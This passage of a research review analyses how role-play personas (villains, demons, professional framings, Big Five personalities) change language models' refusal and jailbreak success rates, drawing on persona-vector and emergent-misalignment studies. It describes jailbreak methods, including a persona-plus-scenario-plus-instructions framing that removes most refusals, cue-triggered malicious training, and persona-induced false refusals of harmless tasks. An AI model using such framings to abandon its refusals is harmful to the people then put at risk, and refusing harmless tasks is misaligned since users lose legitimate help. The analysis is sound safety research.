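Researchers can also vary distance without introducing a villain by changing the language of the conversation. Yoo and colleagues built a direction that contrasts the assistant with five roles from the far end of the published axis. Its cosine similarity with that axis was 0.831. Projections on this direction were about 47 in languages with plentiful web text and about 20 in languages with little. A researcher could ask the plain assistant the same harmful questions in both groups of languages and check whether it gives more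 harmful answers where projections are lower. However, differences in safety training could also explain such a result, since developers probably do less of it in languages with little text.

### What counted as a harmful answer

This experiment measured the attack success rate, not the refusal rate. The judge looked for information that a person could use to do harm. Its categories ranged from flat refusal, through related but unhelpful answers, to complete help. Its instructions set a high bar for the most serious categories, so a menacing speech without practical content should not have qualified.

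Some questions in the dataset look harmless. One, written for a tax evader, asks how to reduce overhead costs. A model playing an honest accountant can answer it with ordinary business advice, while one playing the tax evader may describe illegal schemes. Neither refuses, but only the tax evader's answer is harmful. On questions like this, near and distant characters differ in how they interpret the request, so the difference in harm doesn't show whether refusals have weakened.

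Other questions are worded as if the person answering were a criminal, because Shah and colleagues wrote them for a particular villain. The ransomware question, for example, asks the character about its own methods. A reviewer character can reply that it has none, but a demon may accept the premise and elaborate. This wording could therefore produce a wider gap between respectable and wicked characters than a neutral request for the same information would.

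Averaging over 44 kinds of harm may hide characters that are dangerous in only one area. For example, a smuggler who answered every question in two categories and none in the others would average 4.5% if each category had the same number of questions. That is no higher than the worst of the three models without a role. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* found that the same persona trait can have markedly different effects on different models and attacks, which is another reason to doubt that a character has one fixed level of danger.

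The judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers. It probably mistakes fewer than 8.4% of harmless answers for harmful ones, since it classed at most 4.5% of answers as harmful when the models had no role. But those answers were in the Assistant's usual style. Distant characters are often theatrical, and if the judge is more likely to mistake harmless theatrical answers for harmful ones, its errors would increase with distance and inflate the correlation. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report the judge's agreement with humans separately for near and distant characters.

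### How far the result extends

The correlation of 0.39 is less precise than a sample of 2,750 openings would normally make it. The ten openings for each role share an instruction and a character, so they are not independent evidence about characters in general. If all the openings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.36 to 0.42. With one independent observation per role, it would run from about 0.28 to 0.49. Even then, chance is very unlikely to explain the whole correlation, but it could explain part of the difference between 0.39 and 0.52.

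The choice of roles also affects the result. Lu and colleagues say their list is probably incomplete. The correlation would have been weaker if most of the distant characters had been hermits and romantics, and stronger if most had been demons. The figures describe these 275 roles and may not hold for the characters that users request.

Lu and colleagues give few detailed results that would help readers judge how much the list matters. They plot the rates of harmful answers only for Qwen and don't say which correlation belongs to which model. Their appendix doesn't give these rates for individual roles in this experiment, so it is unclear whether a few extreme villains account for most of the correlation or whether harm rises across many kinds of character. They also don't compare distance with a simpler predictor, such as a person's rating of how malicious each character is. Such a rating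 might predict harmful answers better, given the example of the angel and the demon.

The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and none was a frontier model when Lu and colleagues tested it. None reasoned step by step before answering, because Gemma and Llama weren't trained to and the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Reasoning first might help a model detect that a role is leading it towards a harmful answer, or the model might reason in character. Lu and colleagues call for tests on frontier and reasoning models.

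As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the 275-role experiment on other models. Later studies cover parts of the question. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures how models drift from the helpful-assistant style during long coding sessions, using their written output instead of their activations. Responses that a judge scored as having drifted also tended to differ in structure, so the drift does not seem to be just the judge's impression. The study examines practical consequences such as breaking a required output format and writing unnecessarily long responses, but not whether drift makes models more likely to help with harmful requests.

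## Which kinds of distant character are the most harmful?

Among characters far from the Assistant persona, malicious ones tend to give the most harmful answers. In the 275-role experiment, for example, the demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel, although Lu and colleagues found the two about equally far from the Assistant.

Distance can't explain that difference, and neither can strangeness, since both characters are supernatural. The obvious remaining difference is moral.

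One comparison is weak evidence, though, especially without the two rates. The word "demon" also suggests what sort of answer the user wants, so a model that was only following instructions could produce the same gap.

### Does persona space have a moral dimension?

Of the three models, only Qwen has a component among its first three that looks like a moral dimension. This is its third component, which sets caregivers and healers against hackers and spies. The roles' positions on Llama's third component correlate only moderately (0.56) with their positions on Qwen's. Llama's has the idealist and the altruist at one end, and the robot, the mathematician, the virus and the examiner at the other. A virus and a mathematician have little in common morally, and Lu and colleagues tentatively describe this component as running from passionate to robotic. Gemma's third component is almost unrelated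 to either and separates solitary figures, such as the archaeologist and the philosopher, from teachers and tutors.

Even in Qwen, the label "moral" fits only loosely, because the robot is grouped with the hackers and spies. When Lu and colleagues mapped traits instead of roles, Qwen's third component had "benevolent", "forgiving" and "empathetic" at one end, and "callous" and "cynical" at the other, along with "erudite" and "specialized". Coldness and expertise partly overlap on this map, so a character's position doesn't show how malicious it is. The researchers acknowledge that their interpretations of these components are mostly qualitative and would need further experiments to confirm.

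Principal component analysis finds whatever varies most among the chosen roles. That may not be malice, so a researcher who wants to measure malice has to look for it directly.

### Building a direction for malice

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a way to do this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that stands for one trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Lu and colleagues used the same approach for their 240 traits:

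1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts for the trait. One prompt in each pair encourages it, and the other discourages it.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100 (a strong expression of it). The researchers keep a trait only if at least ten pairs differ by 50 points or more.
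4. They average the activations over the tokens of each set of answers and subtract one average from the other.

For evil, the last step is:

v(evil) = mean activation with evil encouraged − mean activation with evil discouraged

The Assistant Axis captures everything that distinguishes the assistant from role play, including style. A persona vector instead comes from comparing two sets of answers that address the same questions but should differ mainly in one trait. On the invented map used earlier, the gentle ghost at (−2, 3) and the murderous warlord at (−2, −3) were equally far from the assistant. If malice points straight down on that map, the warlord's projection onto it is 3 and the ghost's is −3. The ruthless consultant at (4, −5) has the highest projection, 5.

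Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested whether such a direction tracks behavior. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 14B to answer health questions maliciously when a cue was present and normally otherwise. They then compared each answer's projection onto the evil direction with a judge's score of how evil the answer was. The projection and the score rose together, and both stayed near their usual levels when the cue was absent.

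They also found much higher projections in successful jailbreaks, which framed a request to suit an evil character, than in direct harmful requests that failed. However, the researchers averaged the activations over the answers themselves. A harmful answer in an evil voice contains evil text and a refusal doesn't, so the projection may partly measure what the model wrote rather than the state that led to it. The jailbreak comparison also changes both the framing and the outcome, so comparing successful and failed attempts with the same framing would be more informative. Su and colleagues describe their evidence from persona vectors as correlational.

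### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, found a similar signal without choosing a trait in advance. It studied why training GPT-4o on insecure code or bad advice makes the model malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 2.1 million features, then looked for those that became more active after the harmful training.

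The researchers named the feature with the strongest effect on misaligned behavior "toxic persona". In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model answered in the style of a comically evil character. When they weakened it in the maliciously trained models, those models gave malicious answers less often. These interventions provide causal evidence, unlike the projections in Su and colleagues' study.

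Wang and colleagues then tested whether the feature's activation distinguishes persona jailbreaks from other prompts. They collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts from the internet and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and used another model, o3-mini, to identify the jailbreaks that use a persona. The feature's peak activation was higher for a random persona jailbreak than for a random ordinary instruction about 96% of the time, and than for a random jailbreak of another kind about 93% of the time. These are AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

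The second figure is more interesting because both groups consist of attempts to get around a model's rules. A feature that only detected forbidden requests should not separate the two groups so well. But these figures describe only the prompts, so they don't show that prompts with higher activations were more likely to succeed.

These results are also limited evidence about distant characters in general, because the judge counted a prompt as a persona jailbreak only if it described an unusual and transgressive character in detail. That excludes gentle ghosts and hermits. Finding out whether the feature tracks malice or just strangeness would require measuring it on characters that are equally strange but harmless.

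The same study suggests that bad characters come in more than one kind. Several of the other features that most strongly affected misalignment were related to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led the model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas strengthening a satire feature increased factual errors. Two characters that are equally bad overall might therefore be dangerous in different ways.

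### Harm without malice

A character can help with a harmful request without wishing anyone harm if it lacks the Assistant's objections. Su and colleagues trained models on three characters: an evil one, a sycophantic one that flatters and agrees with the user, and a hallucinating one that confidently makes things up. They sent 100 harmful requests, framed to suit each character, and counted an answer as a success only if it gave practical help.

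The original models complied with 0% or 1% of the requests. After training, the evil character complied with 76% in Llama 3.1 8B and 81% in Qwen2.5 14B. The hallucinating character was nearly as harmful, at 72% and 81%, and the sycophantic one complied with 56% and 45%.

The figure for the hallucinating character may overstate the danger, since a judge can mistake confident but false instructions for practical help. It is also unclear why a tendency to invent facts would make a model more willing to help with a crime. The flattering character's compliance is easier to explain, because a character that wants to please has a reason to agree to requests. Training a model to take on such characters can also weaken its refusals in general. But models that took on a character only when a cue was present still refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests without the cue, so most of the change seems to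 depend on the character being active.

A model can also lack refusals without becoming generally malicious. Wang and colleagues studied a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request and never trained to refuse. Only 7% of its answers on their main test were misaligned, and these came from a few narrow areas. The term that matters in the earlier formula is *r*(*c*), the chance that a character would decline. Malice can make it low, but so can indifference or eagerness to please, so amoral experts need separate treatment.

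### Villains

*Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is one of two studies that look specifically at villains among models trained to play fictional characters. It trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each on the dialogue of a different character. The average refusal rate on a standard set of 520 harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, with larger drops for more villainous characters.

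*The Rise of Darkness* (2025) used the same collection of 95 characters, classed 21 of them as villains, and varied the share of villain dialogue in the training data from none to half. As the share rose, scores on safety tests fell steadily and scores for role play improved. Every version went through the same kind of training, so the extra harm probably comes from the villains rather than from the training itself.

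But villains can't account for the whole decline that Zhao and colleagues found. If all 21 villain models had stopped refusing completely and the other 74 had refused as often as before, the average would have fallen by 98.5 × 21/95, or about 21.8 percentage points. It fell by 23.7 points, so some of the other characters must have refused less too. They probably contributed much more than the remaining 1.9 points, since it is unlikely that every villain model stopped refusing completely.

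That doesn't prove that playing a decent character weakens refusals. Zhao and colleagues note that even harmless training data can make a model less safe, so part of the fall may be unrelated to character. The effect also varies by model. With the same ten selected characters and the same requests, the refusal rate fell by 22 percentage points in Llama, 11 in Qwen2.5 7B and 6 in Gemma 2 9B. These differences must come from the models or how they responded to training.

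*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes models' portrayals of villains less convincing, so a model prompted to play a villain may also be milder than the character.

### Non-human beings

Ghosts and sea monsters are among the characters farthest from the Assistant, but there is little evidence that they are especially dangerous, as they would be if distance alone predicted harm. The angel and the demon are both non-human, and the difference between them suggests that what a character is like matters more than whether it is human.

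Non-human characters also occupy more than one region of persona space. The ghost and the leviathan stand out on the first component, whereas the swarm, the hive and the egregore (a kind of group mind) are near one end of the second component in both Qwen and Llama, with individuals such as the teenager and the amateur at the other end. An average over all non-human roles would combine characters that the models represent quite differently.

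Non-human characters can't be ranked by harmfulness without published rates for individual roles. A hive may be a useful test case because it is very unlike an individual assistant in its nature rather than its goals. If a model playing a hive refuses as often as it does when playing the Assistant, that would be evidence against the claim that distance alone predicts jailbreak success.

One example shows how a likeable non-human character might weaken refusals. Zhao and colleagues named their paper after Po, the giant panda hero of the film *Kung Fu Panda*. In their illustration, a model trained to play Po uses his playful manner to justify a harmful action. If this is typical, a character's tone can be enough to make a harmful request seem like part of the fun, even when the character isn't a villain. But this is a single illustration, and the model was trained on Po's dialogue, not just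 given a role prompt.

### Historical figures

The main evidence on historical figures concerns offensive speech by an early version of ChatGPT. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 version with 90 personas, including 69 public figures from the past and present. Most of the analysis used requests to say something negative about a country, religion, profession or other group. An automated tool scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest score from five attempts at each request. They also measured how often ChatGPT responded to such requests at all.

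| Persona | Chance of responding | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| "A good person" | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| "A normal person" | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Businesspeople | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Sportspeople | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Journalists | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Dictators | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| "A bad person" | 0.96 | 0.62 |

Playing a businessperson made ChatGPT four times as likely to respond as it was without a persona, but raised toxicity only from 0.11 to 0.15. This fits a combination of the any-role and values versions of the prediction, because many roles made the model more likely to respond, while the character largely determined how toxic the response was.

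The researchers also had an older OpenAI model estimate the probability that each persona was "bad". These estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with toxicity. That is higher than the correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between distance and harmful answers in the 275-role experiment, but the models and outcomes differed, so we can't conclude that badness is the better predictor. The estimates also reflect a model's view of a person's reputation, which may be unfair.

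Comparing individual politicians is a little like comparing the angel and the demon. Toxicity was 0.13 for Nelson Mandela, 0.23 for Winston Churchill and 0.35 for Richard Nixon. All three were twentieth-century heads of government, so distance from a chatbot seems unlikely to explain the nearly threefold difference between Mandela and Nixon, although nobody measured their distances.

Journalists scored almost twice as high as businesspeople, so a reputation for wickedness doesn't fully explain the scores. Journalists often express strong opinions in public, and a model imitating them may do the same. Scores also depended on the request. When the personas only had to continue phrases taken from the web, dictators averaged 0.16 and businesspeople 0.11, while "a bad person" still reached 0.42. A dictator's name seems to have had a large effect mainly when the user invited an insult.

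OpenAI has replaced that model many times since, so these results are weak evidence of how a current system would respond to the same personas. Later studies of role play have mostly addressed other questions. Zhao and colleagues and *The Rise of Darkness*, for instance, compare characters by how villainous they are, not by whether they were real people.

### Offensive speech and practical help

Insulting a country in the voice of a dictator may hurt people, but the insult is in character and requires no special knowledge. Practical help with a crime gives the user an ability they might not otherwise have. A character could readily provide one and not the other. A bigot with no technical skill might produce abuse but no useful instructions, while a courteous smuggler might give useful instructions without insulting anyone.

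There is some evidence that toxic output and weakened refusals don't always occur together. *Persistent Personas?* found that models answered unsafe requests more often with an assigned persona than without one in every category except discrimination, which is probably the closest category to what Deshpande and colleagues measured. The toxicity widely reported in 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to which kinds of unsafe request personas make later models more likely to answer. The comparison is loose because the studies used different personas and requests.

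The questions in the 275-role experiment come from a dataset that mixes the two kinds of harm. In one example that Lu and colleagues print, the user asks a racist to describe an ideal society, and an answer would be mostly offensive opinion. In another, the user asks a dishonest private investigator about getting into other people's accounts, and an answer would be practical help. A single rate over all the questions can't show which kind of harm a demon role adds. The existing answers could be sorted by kind of harm to give separate rates, without running new conversations.

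### How to separate distance from malice

None of these studies varied a character's distance and morality independently. An obvious way to do so would be to give the same harmful requests to four groups of characters: near and decent, near and malicious, far and decent, and far and malicious. The table uses invented numbers to show the rates of harmful answers we would expect under each of four explanations.

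| Explanation | Near, decent (accountant) | Near, malicious (ruthless consultant) | Far, decent (angel) | Far, malicious (demon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only distance matters | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Only malice matters | 2% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Harm requires both | 2% | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Each adds some harm | 2% | 11% | 11% | 20% |

Comparing the angel with the demon rules out only the first row. Adding the ruthless consultant distinguishes the second row from the third, and the two middle columns together identify the fourth row.

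One number summarizes whether malice does more damage far from the Assistant:

interaction = (demon − angel) − (consultant − accountant)

It is 18 percentage points if harm requires both distance and malice, and zero in the other three rows. The separate effects of distance and malice distinguish those three rows from one another.

Each group needs many characters, because a single angel or consultant may be unusual. If rates within a group typically differ from the group's average by 15 points, then with 20 characters per group the standard error of the interaction is √(4 × 15²/20), or about 6.7 points. An interaction of 18 points would be 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is fairly convincing. Adding more requests for the same characters would help much less, since most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of characters.

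Researchers would have to measure how the groups differ instead of trusting their labels. They could write far more characters than they need, have the model answer neutral questions as each one, and keep those that match on the Assistant Axis but differ on a persona vector for evil. Because that vector might mainly measure theatrical villainy, people should also rate the characters' malice independently. The role descriptions should have the same length and format, and none should tell the character to ignore rules. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a system prompt with unsafe guidelines reduced a model's refusal rate from 91.4% to 63.3%, a drop large enough to hide a difference between characters.

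The requests should be neutral too, and researchers should score refusals, practical help and offensive language separately. Otherwise, a demon character that insults the user and refuses to help would score much the same as one that politely explains how to commit a crime.

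## Do roles close to the assistant also weaken refusals?

When a user simply asks for something harmful, a model playing a tutor or an engineer refuses almost as reliably as the plain assistant, which is what we would expect if distance from the Assistant persona predicted jailbreak success. But if the user also applies a separate jailbreak technique, an ordinary role like these can make the model much more or much less likely to comply, and it is hard to tell in advance which.

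Most of the evidence comes from *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, in which Park and colleagues gave seven chat models five personas based on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each persona was a short description, in the system prompt, of someone who scores high on one trait. None of them told the model to ignore its rules.

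### The same attack under five personalities

The researchers used three published attacks, PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN, which need different amounts of access to the model. For each of 50 harmful requests, they prepared the attack against the model without a persona. They then sent the same text to the model under each persona, so only the system prompt changed. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

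None of the personas led to a harmful answer without an attack. This agrees with the 275-role experiment, where openings near the Assistant very rarely led to harmful answers. With an attack, the persona made a large difference for some models. The table gives LAA's success rates.

| Model | No persona | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
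| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |

LAA succeeded at least 90% of the time on the other three models in every condition, so a persona could have raised the rate by at most 10 percentage points.

A conscientious persona raised the number of successful jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B from 1 in 50 to 29 in 50, although Lu and colleagues found "conscientious" to be among the traits nearest the Assistant. The same persona made no difference to Llama 2 13B. On Llama 3.1 8B, the personas mostly made attacks less successful: an extraverted persona cut LAA's success rate from 90% to 38%, and an agreeable one cut AutoDAN's from 54% to 2%.

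Park and colleagues also report that at least one persona raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. Chance alone would produce about 17 or 18, because if the system prompt made no systematic difference, the condition without a persona would have the highest success rate of the six only about one time in six. The largest changes in success rate are much better evidence than this count.

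Even the jump to 58% depends on which requests are tested. On a larger set of 520 requests, the conscientious persona raised success from 1.5% to 53.9%. But on two other sets, LAA never succeeded against Llama 2 7B, with or without a persona. Those two tests used a cruder judge that looks for refusal phrases. This probably doesn't explain the failures, because the same judge found a jump to 56% on the original 50 requests. The results also depend on how randomly the models choose words. In the main experiment, they always chose the most likely next word. With more variation allowed, LAA's success against the plain Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 20%, and the rates for different personas moved closer together.

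The researchers prepared LAA again with each persona in place to check whether personas lowered success in the newer models only because the attack text had been tuned to the plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B's success rates were identical, which is evidence against that explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because the two procedures produced exactly the same attack text about 80% of the time.

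### Fifteen everyday roles

Big Five descriptions are a little artificial, so Park and colleagues also tested 15 role prompts, drawn at random from a public collection of user-shared prompts that they had filtered for length and content. They tested these with LAA on the two Llama 2 models. In the 13B model, the roles changed jailbreak success by −10 to +50 percentage points. The table shows seven of the 15 roles.

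| Role | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 2% |
| Philosophy tutor | 64% | 24% |
| Creative writing coach | 48% | 86% |
| Executive assistant | 38% | 10% |
| English tutor | 18% | 52% |
| Data analyst | 12% | 74% |
| Frontend developer | 6% | 68% |
| Performance engineer | 4% | 20% |

The 10-point drop for the performance engineer is five requests out of 50, so it may be partly due to chance. The 50-point rise for the philosophy tutor is far too large for chance to explain.

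In the 13B model, the order of the roles looks a little like a ranking by distance from the Assistant. Imaginative roles such as the writing coach and a game master (44%) are near the top, and engineers are near the bottom. But an executive assistant reached 38%, even though that role is about as close to the Assistant as a human job can be. The two tutors are also 46 points apart. The philosophy tutor may be farther from the Assistant than the job title suggests, because its prompt encourages open-ended discussion of ethics. Lu and colleagues found that philosophical conversations about AI pull models away from the Assistant.

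The 7B model doesn't follow this pattern. Its data analyst and frontend developer are among the most vulnerable roles, and its philosophy tutor is among the least. Across all 15 roles, the two models' success rates are almost uncorrelated (about −0.09).

This bears on distance even though the researchers never measured it. Lu and colleagues found that models from three different companies order roles very similarly along the main direction of persona space, so two sizes of Llama 2 probably do too. Suppose a role's distance is the same in both models, has a correlation of *r* with success in each, and is all that the two sets of success rates have in common. The correlation between the two sets should then be about:

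*r* × *r* = *r*²

If *r* were 0.9, the two columns would have a correlation of about 0.81. With 15 roles, the 95% confidence interval around −0.09 runs from roughly −0.58 to 0.44, so a value of 0.81 is very unlikely. If *r* were 0.45, in the middle of the range from the 275-role experiment, the expected correlation would be 0.20, which is within the interval. The data are therefore evidence against a strong relationship with distance, but are compatible with a moderate one. The same argument applies to any other single ranking of the roles, such as by wickedness.

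These results don't settle the question. Inside the models, the researchers measured a direction linked to refusal, not the Assistant Axis, so the positions of these roles on the axis are guesses from their job titles. The models have between 7 and 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The role was also only the background to an attack that someone else had designed, so the results show how well refusals hold under attack, which may have little to do with whether a role alone removes them.

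LAA overturned some kinds of refusal more often than others. Across the 520 requests, Llama 2 7B withstood LAA under every persona for 12% of requests about malicious software, compared with 67% of those about terrorist content and 60% of those that endangered children. The last two groups contain only 12 and 10 requests, but an ordinary persona seems to matter less where the model refuses most firmly.

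### Do some personality traits make a model easier to jailbreak?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* that roles close to the assistant also weaken refusals. They studied 16 versions of Llama 2 7B that another team had trained to express the 16 types of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator. This questionnaire sorts people by four pairs of opposites, such as extraversion and introversion. Three attacks succeeded more often against versions that leaned towards extraversion, intuition or feeling. The difference linked to extraversion grew from 1.5% for the weakest attack to 15.9% for the strongest.

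Zhang and colleagues take their explanation from human psychology. Extraverts value interaction, intuitive people are open to new ideas, and feeling types tend to be agreeable, so all three might comply with a harmful request more readily.

The results from Big Five personas don't fit this well. An extraverted persona made Llama 3.1 8B much harder to attack. Agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to feeling. Attacks on the agreeable persona had the lowest success rate, or tied for it, in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and attack where the personas differed, though many of those differences were small. The agreeable description also mentions morality, which may have worked as a mild safety instruction.

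The two studies gave models personalities in different ways, so each could be right about the method it used. Training a model to be extraverted changes its weights, and almost any further training can weaken refusals, whereas a system prompt changes only the context. Personality tests also work poorly on language models. The models' answers shifted so much with the order of the options that Zhang and colleagues gave each model the questionnaire 30 times and averaged the results.

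Another of their findings is hard to reconcile with the distance rule. Eight of the 11 models they tested became more extraverted after alignment training, the stage that makes a model helpful and safe. If extraversion is part of the Assistant persona, an extraverted character should be closer to it and therefore safer, but in the Myers-Briggs models such a character was more vulnerable.

When the model and the attack stay the same, traits have fairly stable effects. Park and colleagues reworded each persona ten times and ran LAA against Llama 2 13B again. Ranked by success rate, the traits kept the same order, from openness at the top to agreeableness at the bottom, and the choice of trait accounted for about 74% of the variation in success. But the average rate rose for every trait. The original agreeable persona had lowered LAA's success from 14% to 6%, while the ten rewordings averaged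 18%, so whether agreeableness protected the model depended on the wording.

*Persona Non Grata* found much more consistency across models. It tested 25 personas, including ones low and high in each Big Five trait, on about 380 harmful requests with no attack. The ranking of personas by danger was similar in all four standard models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. A persona low in conscientiousness was among the worst, giving harmful answers to 35% to 47% of requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, a persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness did so for 3.8%, close to the 3.3% without a persona. These results roughly fit a distance rule, since conscientious characters are near the Assistant and flippant or impulsive ones are far away.

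A conscientious character seems safe when someone asks plainly, but in at least one model it was the most vulnerable to one attack. The studies probably differ mainly because *Persona Non Grata* didn't use an attack. The studies also used different standards to judge answers. Without an attack, Llama 3.1 8B gave no harmful answers under any persona in one study, while in the other its rate of harmful answers averaged 17% across personas.

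A persona's danger could change even without an attack. When *Persona Non Grata* followed each persona description with five harmless sample dialogues in character, Gemma 3 27B's average rate fell from 31.6% to 2.8%. The examples probably steered the model back toward normal behavior, because similar examples with no persona brought Llama's rate slightly below its usual level.

### Does any role at all loosen refusals?

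The results on Llama 2 7B are the best support for the any-role version of the prediction. Park and colleagues tried 20 system prompts on it, five assigning personalities and 15 assigning jobs, and all of them made LAA more successful. But the any-role version predicts similar increases for every role, and the actual increases ranged from 8 to 84 points. It is also unclear whether the roles caused the increases. Testing a system prompt of the same length that described the weather and assigned no role would show whether any unfamiliar text has this effect.

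The reward-dividing experiment in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* offers similar evidence about a milder kind of refusal. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 10% to 24% of the time, depending on how the prompt described the task. Adding one sentence that made the model warm and cooperative lowered the refusal rate below 5% in every version of the prompt, and so did adding one that made it skeptical and independent. Those personas are near opposites, so agreeableness can't explain the drop.

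As Bose acknowledges in the paper, that doesn't show that any persona would do the same. Only one model did this task. Dividing points between fictional groups also harms nobody. The model may have mistaken the task for real discrimination, and a persona may have made it look more like a game. When the groups were openly fictional, naming the experiment had a similar effect, reducing refusals without a persona from 19% to 10%. Even if a role clears up this kind of misunderstanding, it may not make a model more willing to help with a crime.

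How much a persona reduces refusals also depends heavily on the model. *PersonaHate* (2026) compared direct requests for hateful text with requests that used one of 100 personas. With personas, the refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 29.5% in GPT-4o mini, from 100% to 79.9% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 100% to 87.7% in Claude 3 Haiku. The study detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so it doesn't show how many of the other replies were hateful. If the personas were equally far from the Assistant in all three models, distance can't explain why the drops ranged from 12 to 67 points.

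Ordinary personas can also make a model refuse harmless tasks. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2025) tested 16 models with 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, on tasks such as judging whether a text was polite. Some personas increased false refusals in some models, but the effect shrank as models became more capable, and the paper concludes that earlier work probably overestimated it. If the same holds for harmful requests, which the paper did not test, the large swings in Llama 2 may be a poor guide to current systems.

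Some respectable roles strengthen refusals, as the "Safety Monitor" in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* did on all three of the paper's safety test sets. A safety monitor and an executive assistant are both close to the Assistant in manner, but they are supposed to handle suspicious requests quite differently.

### Professional reasons to discuss harm

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li used four professional roles that involve writing about crime and violence: an academic threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a security tester who simulates attackers, and a historian of security breaches. Nobody measured how far these characters are from the Assistant, but analysts and researchers are among the nearest roles on Lu and colleagues' map.

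Refusals fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4% on average under these framings, but the rates varied widely between framings. No model refused more than 1.5% of requests under the academic framing, while three of the four models still refused between 13% and 21% under the historical one. The fourth, Qwen3 14B, refused 99.4% of the plain requests in one of the two test sets but none of the requests under any framing.

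In the Llama and Qwen models, the framed requests also lacked the usual system message, which told the model to be a helpful assistant. The missing message may have added to the drop in those models' refusals, but it can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 2 9B doesn't accept system messages, so neither kind of request had one, and its refusals still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on one test set and from 41.0% to 5.9% on the other.

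Each framing had three parts: a persona with an assignment, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. The results for these framings therefore don't show that playing a professional removes refusals by itself. In a separate experiment, Chowdhury, Chang and Li tested all eight combinations of these parts and handled the system message the same way in each. The table gives averages for three of the models.

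| Parts included | Refused | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

A professional persona by itself did very little. It raised harmful help by less than four points.

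Across all four models, adding the persona to the scenario and instructions raised harmful help by 12.4 points. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. These figures understate the persona's effect because it was added when the models were already giving harmful help to most requests, which left less room for an increase. The other two figures come from prompts without a persona.

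A fairer comparison gives every part the same chance. The three parts can go into a prompt in six different orders, and averaging a part's contribution over all six shares out the total effect. (This average is called the Shapley value.) For the three models in the table, the persona's share works out as:

3.7/3 + 31.2/6 + 24.5/6 + 14.4/3 ≈ 15 points

The four numbers are the increases from using the persona alone and from adding it to the scenario, to the instructions, and to both. The same calculation gives about 24 points for the scenario and 27 for the instructions, out of a total rise of 66. So the persona contributed the least, but it still accounted for nearly a quarter of the rise.

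Most of that share appears only when the persona is combined with other parts of the prompt. This may be because a bare job title is weak evidence about who is speaking, and a detailed scenario makes the character more believable. That would fit the character-bound safety account. The large share for the instructions fits the theory of competing objectives, in which a request to follow detailed directions outweighs the training to refuse. The experiment doesn't show how much it mattered that the character was a *professional*, because the researchers didn't test a villain, a ghost or a bare name in its place.

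The framing also drew answers judged harmful when the requests were harmless. For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one on the same topic. When they put the harmless versions into the security-testing scenario with its instructions but no persona, a judge model still classed 31% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers as harmful and only 14% as useful. The model had little to refuse here, but the scenario called for an account of an attack, and the model often supplied one. Some of the "harmful help" in the table may also come from this effect rather than from weakened refusals.

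In roles like these, *r*(*c*), the chance that a character would decline in the formula from the first section, can be low even for a decent person, because the work involves dangerous subjects. A historian of security breaches, for example, has to discuss them to do the job well. The model's mistake may be to accept the job description too readily rather than to adopt bad values.

### The amoral expert

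An amoral expert, like the ruthless consultant in the invented examples earlier, has the Assistant's skills but not its scruples. There is very little direct evidence about how models behave when they play this kind of character.

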